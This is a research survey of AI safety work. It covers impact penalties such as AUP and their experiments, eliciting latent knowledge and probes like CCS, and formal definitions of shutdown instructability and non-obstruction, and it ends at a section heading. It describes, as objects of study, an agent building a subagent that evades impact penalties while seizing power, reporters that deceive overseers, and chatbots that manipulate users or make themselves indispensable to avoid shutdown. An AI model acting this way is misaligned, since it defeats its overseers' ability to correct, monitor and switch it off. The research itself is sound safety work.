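The construction machinery in the 2015 indifference design showed that a condition on an agent may not cover what the agent builds. Impact penalties have the same weakness. In 2018 a commenter on AUP imagined an agent that releases a copy of itself on the internet, with the sole aim of keeping the measured impact at zero while it takes over the universe. Turner objected that the copy would change the original's ability to pursue other goals, raising it if the original could use the copy and lowering it if the copy got in the way. AUP penalises both changes. The commenter answered that the copy could make the two effects cancel exactly.

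Armstrong developed this objection in 2020. AUP measures what one agent could attain, so that agent can build a powerful subagent that does the main task and keeps the builder's abilities unchanged. Suppose the builder could earn 10 on some auxiliary goal if it did nothing. With an obedient subagent it could earn 100, for a penalty of 90 before weighting. If the subagent locked the builder up, the builder could earn 0, for a penalty of 10. If the subagent left the builder just enough freedom to earn 10, there would be no penalty, even though the subagent itself could act without restriction.

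The stepwise baseline makes this easier. Once the subagent exists, it is there whether or not the builder acts at the next step, so nothing it does by itself counts as a deviation. Prediction helps only at the step when the builder creates the subagent, and only if the auxiliary goals register the change. The subagent has to match all of these goals at once, which may be hard if there are many, but relying on that difficulty means assuming the subagent will not be clever enough to overcome it. Measuring what *any* agent could attain would close the gap, but the designer would then need a definition of an agent that covers everything the builder might make.

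### Experiments in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in Q-learning agents on small grids. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs, scaling them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one.

In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting state as baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, and every measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. In a third world, the agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline, because both pushes are irreversible and receive the same penalty. The other two measures scored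 close to 1.

An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, because those worlds test for harm that the penalties cause. Only the box shows a benefit from the penalties. The experimenters tried eight values of β, the penalty's weight, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who could score agents this way outside a test would have little need for an impact penalty. The results therefore show that each world has a suitable weight, but not how to find it.

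Turner and colleagues changed one feature of AUP at a time in five gridworlds. The agents had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and λ = 0.67. All agents except the model-free version and the ordinary learner planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

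| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalty on decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
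| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

These failures are what one would expect from the arguments about baselines. The model-free version could not look ahead, so its penalty for disabling the switch was too small to deter it. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised increases as well as decreases, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals. In the crate world, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports their idea that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes with the ability to pursue others.

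In four of the worlds, an agent passes only if it also does its job, so an idle agent fails. In the off-switch world, however, the agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is to leave the switch alone and fail at the task. An agent that never moves achieves this result.

### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a harder test than gridworlds, which have a few dozen states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley described side effects as a large unsolved problem, and thought that both relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

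*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to four SafeLife tasks with billions of states. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward ignored side effects, which the experimenters measured by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

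Random reward functions over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize that number, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

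The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty. In the easiest task of creating grey cells, AUP had 27.8 per cent of PPO's side effects. In a version with more green cells, it had 63 per cent and earned less reward. In the task of removing red cells, AUP avoided only a quarter of the side effects. It did best in a world where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, earning 111 per cent of PPO's reward with 39 per cent of its side effects. An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the start, often caused fewer side effects where nothing else was moving, but earned less reward. In the world with the yellow cells, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

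These results are better than one might expect from a reward function that nobody had designed, but the experimenters tested the agents in the same environments they had trained them in. Adding auxiliary reward functions had helped in the gridworlds, but here agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

An idle agent still gets a perfect side-effect score of 0 because it never disturbs a green cell, so the score means little without the reward. With a final λ of 0.5, the AUP agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

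### Adjusting the weight during use

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use AUP's penalty to supervise AI agents that may be more capable than their overseers. They list three limitations of the original AUP: it requires learning how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

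In place of auxiliary rewards, they use scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. At each step there is a conservative baseline action $a_0$, such as deferring to a person, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where *U* is the agent's own rating and $q_i$ is the score from overseer *i*. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action is expensive if their scores for it differ a lot from their scores for the baseline.

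Overman and Bayati prove that, under mild conditions, the agent always picks the baseline action once λ is high enough. The agent prefers the baseline to an action with a positive penalty when λ exceeds that action's advantage in *U* divided by its penalty. With finitely many actions and states, there is a largest such ratio, so λ can exceed them all. The objection in Shah's construction was that the agent always falls back on inaction, but here the fallback makes the guarantee possible, because some setting of λ then prevents harm, provided that the baseline action is harmless.

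To keep the agent from staying there, they adjust λ after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η determines how fast λ changes. If α is 0.1, a step with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.9η, and nine harmless steps lower it by the same amount. An agent that does nothing harmful for long enough therefore gets more freedom, and in the long run the average harm is at most α. In experiments on coding tasks and text-based games, the observed rates were close to the targets.

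This gives designers a way to set the weight, but they have to accept some harm and be able to observe it. One disaster in a thousand steps also averages out to a low rate, so the method is a poor fit for the irreversible catastrophes that Turner's list was about.

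## Counterexamples as a research method: criteria for honest answers, 2021 to 2026

Overman and Bayati's method works only if somebody can observe the harm. Operators who can't see what an AI system has done might ask the system, but then they need it to answer honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a system to do this. They also turned the search for degenerate satisfiers into a procedure. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a model that does well in training but still gives dishonest answers. The builder must then either argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or propose something new.

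### The diamond in the vault

In the report's example, an AI protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Its main component is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake in a way that would look perfect on video.

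To predict that video, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". They don't define knowledge formally. A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and relies on the truth to make its predictions.

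The obvious training method is to ask about scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers, and to reward the reporter for giving those answers. The intended result is a "direct translator", which finds the part of the predictor's calculation that represents the diamond and describes it in human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and name the corresponding place.

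A "human simulator" would do as well in training as the direct translator. It infers what a person watching the predicted video would believe. In simple scenes people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there. The human simulator is a harmful satisfier because an AI that relies on it will favour plans that fool people. If people mislabel some of the training scenes, it scores better than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes.

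Better training data excludes this human simulator but not similar ones. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the video truthfully. A reporter that imitates the spectators now makes mistakes in training, but one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts does not. If the operator exploited one of a hundred known software faults, this reporter checks all hundred, but it still misses an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

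The builder can then let AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a neural network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that leaves people understanding it. This counts as a counterexample because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the AI without an honest reporter. If honesty takes too many resources, they expect somebody to build the dishonest version.

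### Five penalties and the reporters that survive them

The builder's other option is to penalise some structural feature of the human simulator. Training then minimises the reporter's errors plus the penalty. Neither the human simulator nor the honest reporter makes errors on the training questions, so training selects the one with the lower penalty.

One candidate criterion is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code, and the dictionary for a predictor that represents solid objects takes 100. The dictionary for a predictor that represents atoms or fields might take 2,000. The simulator's length depends on people and not on the predictor, so it still takes 1,000 lines, and training selects it.

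A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. To answer even one question, the simulator must work through a person's whole picture of the world, while the translator can look the answer up. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the lookup may be slow, and the penalty will favor the simulator if the training questions are easy to reason about in human terms. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the one about complexity, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A clever set of hard questions might make that advantage decisive.

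The builder can also penalise reporters for waiting. The predictor computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so a translator can answer earlier than a simulator, which has to wait for the video. The breaker describes a reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. A robber might tamper with the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is already certain that nobody will see a theft but still open whether there will be one, so the reporter outputs "safe" at once.

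The builder also penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. This should catch the simulator, which needs only the video, but spare the translator, which would produce gibberish if somebody rearranged the predictor's variables. The breaker responds with a reporter that contains a description of its own predictor. It simulates a human if the predictor it is given matches that description, and outputs nonsense otherwise. The added description is short if the predictor is a physical model with a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Such a model also defeats the penalties on complexity and time, because it is simple to describe but has a huge number of variables.

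The last proposal compares answers across situations. If two scenes are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, it is probably a simulator. A more sophisticated reporter would give answers that pass whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They also suspect that it sometimes takes less computation than translating, but they admit that the argument is far from conclusive.

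These counterexamples are sketches, not theorems. The writers believed they could make them precise, though several depend on a very particular kind of predictor. The writers came away fairly optimistic. They had expected the hard part to be finding any training objective that favours the translator, but several of their penalties seemed to handle the simplest human simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

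### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need to think of a new one. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. In total, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

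No prize came near the $50,000 on offer, and a winning entry only had to require a new counterexample from the breaker, not solve the problem. The contest therefore produced many new ideas for the builder but is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable. ARC then turned to the mathematical question of how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, which it described as central to its approach.

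### A consistency condition for knowledge

Most of the reporters in the vault exist only as descriptions. A year later, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a criterion, precise enough for others to prove theorems about, for finding knowledge in real language models. The method was meant to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without using the model's own answers or any answers from people. It relied on the fact that true answers are logically consistent. If "Yes" is the right answer to "Are cats mammals?", then "No" is wrong.

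Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activations for both and removes the average difference between the two groups, so that the word "Yes" doesn't give the game away. It then trains a probe, a small function that turns the activations for a statement into a number between 0 and 1. The number is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities of the two statements, training minimises the average of

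$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every statement, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to require confidence. The second term would not be enough alone, because a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to every statement.

On ten sets of questions, CCS answered 71.2 per cent correctly, averaged over five models. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the experimenters put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead the models, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few other features of a language model are likely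 to be consistent in the way that truth is.

### Every set of answers fits the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition cannot be what picks out the truth. Let *h* be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might return 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Their Theorem 1 states that some probe gives exactly the answers in *h* and has the lowest possible loss. The probe is

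$$p^+=h(q),\qquad p^-=1-h(q).$$

The two numbers add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The table applies the formula to two of Burns and colleagues' examples, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?".

| Probe | Cats: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Sum: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Opposite of the correct answers | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
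| "Yes" to both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "No" to both | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rejects every statement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The condition excludes some probes, but it doesn't rule out any answers. Two yes-or-no questions can be answered in only four ways, and all four have a loss of zero. Similarly, any reward function fits Dana's behaviour if one may choose the planner freely. Burns and colleagues had already faced one symptom of this problem. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so in their tests they used whichever labelling was more accurate.

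Theorem 2 covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. It uses a corrected confidence term because the original favours low probabilities for no good reason. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value, on any set of questions, leaves a probe's loss unchanged. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the flipped probe gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sums are 1.1 and 0.9, equally far from 1, and both pairs are equally confident. The loss is therefore 0.02 in each case, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Flipping the right questions can turn any trained probe into one that gives any set of answers at the same loss.

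The theorems show that such probes exist as functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simple linear probe may be unable to express them and that training may not find them. Whether training finds them depends on what it favours, and the researchers knew of no argument that it favours knowledge, so they ran experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The main experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probe had to tell whether a review was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They tested CCS and two standard methods that look for the largest differences or clusters in the activations. With the words added, all three classified the reviews no better than chance. The standard methods mostly detected the added word instead. CCS's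 results varied widely across 50 random starting points, and in a substantial number of runs it perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

Real data does not contain artificial insertions like the word "shed", so the next experiment added a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and gave her opinion of each review, which the experimenters chose at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a small version of the human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues mention a more mundane possibility, that the probe only detects whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

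In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers about companies, but did not include her answer to the question. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers for companies and correct answers for everything else, while the standard methods mostly gave correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and one of the standard methods agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy would explain. That method ignores consistency, so the consistency condition probably contributed little even where CCS succeeded.

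Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model would resemble truth, so people could examine each one and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Adding more logical conditions would rule out features that track irrelevant words like "banana", but might leave all the features that represent what a particular person or group believes.

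### Later criteria, 2025 and 2026

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced consistency between a statement and its negation with coherence across a whole set of answers. Their method gives a label $y_i$ to each example $x_i$ and looks for the set of labels *D* that maximises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

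The sum is high if a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, α is a weight, and $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions. Wen and colleagues included $I(D)$ because labelling everything the same would make every label easy to predict. For questions of fact and mathematics, they check that two different answers to the same question are not both labelled true. This rules out labelling everything true, but still allows labelling everything false. The search starts from a few random labels and adds others one by one. It evidently did not end with everything labelled false, since models trained on its labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

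One of their tests separates truth from human opinion. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, so a reporter that simulated them should score about the same. The method reached 80 per cent. It failed completely on another task, where the experimenters defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, the model had no way to learn this preference.

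*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. Many sets of answers are coherent, but on this account the pretrained model acts as a prior that favours some of them because of what it learned from its original data. This is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' theorem. It also implies that the method fails if the prior favours something else over truth.

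In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data is too easy, because no feature in it stands out more than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets that remove each of these advantages and tried a range of methods, including some that train on easy questions with known answers to improve results on hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining methods helped only in part, and the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues had found in their banana experiment remained.

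Other researchers have trained models whose knowledge they control, so they can check the answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying knowledge of it. The most effective techniques for eliciting the fact involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which simple probes recovered correct answers even when the models gave wrong ones. These results show that a model can have knowledge it doesn't express, but the models in these studies conceal only what researchers trained them to conceal.

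*MechELK* (2026) adds a causal test meant to separate real knowledge from features that merely correlate with it. It reports a 78.3 per cent success rate on questions where the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. A causal test would remove features that play no part in the model's reasoning, but the model might well use Alice's opinion in its reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem as a choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. It trains a model with information about how good the evaluator is, in the hope that the model will behave well when told the evaluator is ideal. The breaker from 2021 would presumably ask whether the model extrapolates to someone who knows the truth or only to a very careful human.

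### How much a worst case proves

Christiano defends this way of working in *My research methodology*. He rejects a training method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He counts a story as plausible until someone finds a contradiction in it. His example is an AI that predicts the world by simulating every atom, which turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A coarser simulation in unfamiliar terms raised the same difficulty, so he kept the objection and repaired the counterexample, whereas the pupils in Lakatos repair the conjecture.

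Christiano uses such a strict standard mainly because a method that works because people can still outwit the AI might fail soon after they no longer can, and experiments on weaker systems might give no warning. The standard also saves time, since thinking of one way for a method to fail is faster than predicting how it will behave. Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

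Many people object that real neural networks don't learn models like the ones in these stories. On this view, the human simulator isn't a practical concern if training never produces it. A worst-case standard may also reject methods that would have worked. For example, training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones, and the report on the vault does not rule this out.

Christiano accepts that real networks will be messier than his examples, but says they will probably still do some things that resemble logical deduction or simple physical modelling. He knows of no safety method that works *because* a network is complicated, so a method that fails for simple reasoning will probably also fail for a mixture that includes it. As for the bridge, engineers know how to design one that stands, but nobody has yet described a training method known to produce honest answers from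 an AI that understands more than its overseers. He puts the chance that only experiments will matter at about 50 per cent.

The objectors' best evidence is that methods without any guarantee keep doing well in tests. But most tests use questions whose answers people know, and a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers to those. The blog posts are an exception and favour the objectors, although nobody there was trying to hide anything from the annotators. The experiments with Alice favour Christiano, because ordinary training found an unwanted feature that met the criterion, but only after the experimenters had made it prominent.

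Predicting a failure, rather than just refuting a guarantee, requires showing that training could easily select the bad model over the good one. The probe that counts letters meets Burns and colleagues' condition perfectly, but there is no reason to expect it in practice. In the vault example, the breaker tries to show what training would select by comparing length and computing time, but these comparisons rest on guesses about how large predictors will represent the world.

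## Shutdown definitions and the agent that is always off, 2020 to 2026

Operators who cannot trust a system's answers may still be able to switch it off, but they have to know when. The indifference designs of the 2010s gave an agent no reason to help them decide. Since 2020, researchers have looked for definitions of shutdown behaviour that account for the operator as well as the agent.

### Non-obstruction

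In 2020 Alex Turner, who had proposed attainable utility preservation, asked why anyone wants a corrigible agent. He answered that people want an AI that does not get in their way, whatever their goals turn out to be.

He illustrated this with a small game. With the AI off, a person can end up with donuts or a dog. With the AI on, the AI decides the outcome, and it can also produce pancakes, which the person could not get alone. An AI that always produces pancakes suits people who like pancakes best, but anyone who wanted a dog would have done better to leave it off. Turner called an AI non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals $\mathcal S$ if

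$$V_P(\text{on})\ge V_P(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal } P \text{ in } \mathcal S.$$

Here $V_P(\text{on})$ is the value a person pursuing *P* can expect once the AI is running, and $V_P(\text{off})$ is the value if nobody switches it on. The set of goals should be broad, because designers do not know which goal is right.

On this view, being able to correct an AI is only a means. Turner imagined an AI that hurts one random person every day, does nothing else, and never resists when somebody modifies it or switches it off. This AI is corrigible in the literal sense, but harmful. Non-obstruction rules it out for any goal that the injuries set back.

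Useless and harmful agents can satisfy the new criterion too. An AI that hides, replaces the little energy it used and later destroys itself obstructs nobody, but it doesn't help anyone. The baseline is also a problem, as it was for impact penalties, because an AI that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive if another AI was about to do so anyway. A commenter objected that the criterion depends mostly on the function that predicts how a person with a given goal would behave. That function is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it can't be determined from behaviour alone.

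### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines non-obstruction and a version of corrigibility, and proves how the two are related. Its running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some users value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore a request to stop and open a new window.

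In their model, the agent first makes a decision, such as whether to manipulate the user. The human then makes a request *H*, where *H* = 0 means "shut down". The agent then makes a second decision, which leads to a result *S*, where *S* = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents are off. The last variable is the human's utility *U*, which the 2015 model left out. Because the second decision is separate from the result, the model can represent an agent that tries to obey but has already built machines that no longer respond.

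They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. The condition of obedience is

$$P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1.$$

The intervention *do*(*H* = 0) covers requests that the human would never make. Without it, a chatbot with a broken off switch would count as obedient if its users never asked it to shut down. Carey and Everitt's "weakly" shutdown instructable policies are obedient only in this weaker sense. Because *S* includes subagents, the condition also excludes an agent that switches itself off and leaves a copy running.

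Vigilance concerns the human. Writing $pa_H$ for what the human can observe, the human is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid pa_H]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid pa_H]\;\Rightarrow\;H=0,$$

where $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if the agent is off. In words, people ask for shutdown whenever they should expect to be better off with the agent off. The policy has to ensure this with certainty, which excludes a chatbot that lies about what it is doing. A vigilant human may ask too often, and somebody who always asks is vigilant however little they know.

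An agent can pass both tests by making itself indispensable. Suppose a system takes over a hospital's power supply and dismantles the backup generators. Switching it off would now cost 100, and leaving it on costs 5, because it diverts electricity to its own projects. A vigilant human does not ask for shutdown, since losing 5 is better than losing 100. The system would obey if anyone asked, so it is obedient. Carey and Everitt exclude it with a third condition, caution, which requires that switching the agent off do no harm on average:

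$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0.$$

They prove that any shutdown instructable policy is "beneficial", meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Wherever the agent would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks and an obedient agent is off, so the two are equal. Everywhere else the agent is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over everything the human might observe gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0.$$

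The first inequality comes from obedience and vigilance, and the second is caution.

### Why non-obstruction lets the indispensable agent through

Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction requires a policy to do at least as well as shutdown after every change on a given list. These changes can alter the human's utility function and, with it, the human's behaviour. By Theorem 14, a policy satisfies the first two clauses of Carey and Everitt's own definition, obedience and ensuring vigilance, if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that do not make a vigilant human careless.

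One direction of the theorem follows from the inequality above. For the other, they take a policy that disobeys or misleads the human in some situation, and construct a utility function that assigns an arbitrarily large loss to that lapse, so that the policy does worse than shutdown. Leike and Hutter's buddy environments similarly attach a huge loss to a single departure. The theorem partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

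The equivalence does not include caution, so the hospital system counts as non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt compare leaving the AI running, which gives a loss of 5, with switching it off after it has already dismantled the generators, which gives a loss of 100. Turner had compared the running AI with one that nobody ever switched on, and by that comparison the hospital loses 5 and the system fails.

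Another definition, shutdown alignment, requires the agent to be off whenever it should be, whether or not anyone asks. A shutdown aligned agent can still be obstructive. For example, a chatbot could meet this condition by manipulating its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then doing the opposite of what they ask. If a user's values changed so that they cared only about being obeyed, this chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would score 0.

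### Eight policies for one chatbot

A small version of the chatbot example shows which policies satisfy the definition of shutdown instructability. Suppose keeping the chatbot on is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user, and turning it off is worth 0. The user knows which case holds and asks for shutdown in the bad one, unless the chatbot manipulates the user into asking for it in the good one instead. The chatbot can then obey the request, do the opposite, stay on regardless or switch off regardless. These four responses, each with or without manipulation, make eight policies. All eight are cautious, because being off is always worth 0.

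| Before the request | After the request | Obedient | User vigilant | Expected utility | Shutdown instructable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone | Obeys | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| Leaves the user alone | Inverts | No | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| Leaves the user alone | Always on | No | Yes | 0 | No |
| Leaves the user alone | Always off | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| Manipulates | Obeys | Yes | No | −0.5 | No |
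| Manipulates | Inverts | No | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| Manipulates | Always on | No | No | 0 | No |
| Manipulates | Always off | Yes | Yes | 0 | Yes |

If the chatbot manipulates the user and then obeys, it runs in the bad case, when the user should have asked for shutdown but did not, so vigilance fails. If it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask, it runs only in the good case. The user then never has a reason to ask for shutdown, so vigilance is easy to satisfy, but the chatbot is disobedient.

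Three policies meet the definition. The intended policy leaves the user alone and obeys. The other two are always off, so they obey every request to shut down, and the user cannot fail to be vigilant because the machine never runs. One of these two also manipulates the user into asking for the wrong thing. Both are useless, with an expected utility of exactly 0, the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

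Also requiring an expected utility above 0 leaves only the intended policy. The rest of the definition is still needed, because the policy that manipulates and inverts also scores 0.5. The usefulness condition must also be a separate clause. Carey and Everitt note that a designer can shift any utility function so that 0 represents the required level. But if the designer requires 0.25 and subtracts that amount from every outcome, being off is worth −0.25, so no policy is cautious and even the intended one fails.

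Carey and Everitt do exclude the agent that is always off, but in a theorem and not in the definition. Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown aligned policy must also be weakly shutdown instructable. The agent must be cautious and remain uncertain about what the human wants, its decision must determine whether it shuts down, and there must be "no indiscriminate shutdown":

$$P(S=0)\neq 1.$$

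Adding this clause to the definition would also leave only the intended policy in the table. The clause is generally weaker than requiring positive utility, because a chatbot that stays on but never speaks would satisfy the clause. Neither requirement excludes a chatbot that runs for one satisfied user in a million. To exclude that chatbot, the designer needs a threshold, such as an expected utility of at least 0.4.

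### A cure for cancer and a demand for compute

A usefulness condition does not exclude harmful agents that satisfy a safety definition, because they may also be very useful. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 and the manipulation does 10 worth of harm, letting the agent continue is worth 90, so a vigilant human has no reason to stop it. The definition rules out manipulation that keeps people from asking for a shutdown they need, but it allows an agent to influence their moods, their preferences and their instructions about everything else, as long as it does enough good to make up for it. The agent may also manipulate people into being vigilant.

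Vigilance fails here because it compares the agent's conduct as a whole, benefits and harms together, with shutdown. The human in the example therefore cannot reject the manipulation and keep the cure. A higher threshold for usefulness would make this worse, because it would favour agents that can offer more in exchange for the manipulation.

The definition also seems to let an agent withhold some information, although Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown this way. Suppose that letting a chatbot run is worth +1 or −0.5 with equal probability, and that the user can learn which only if the chatbot reveals it. If it does, the user shuts it down in the bad case, and the expected value is 0.5. If it stays silent, letting it run has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0 for shutting it down, so the user has no reason to request shutdown.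 The silent chatbot is obedient and cautious, and its user is vigilant given what they can observe.

### How the earlier designs fare

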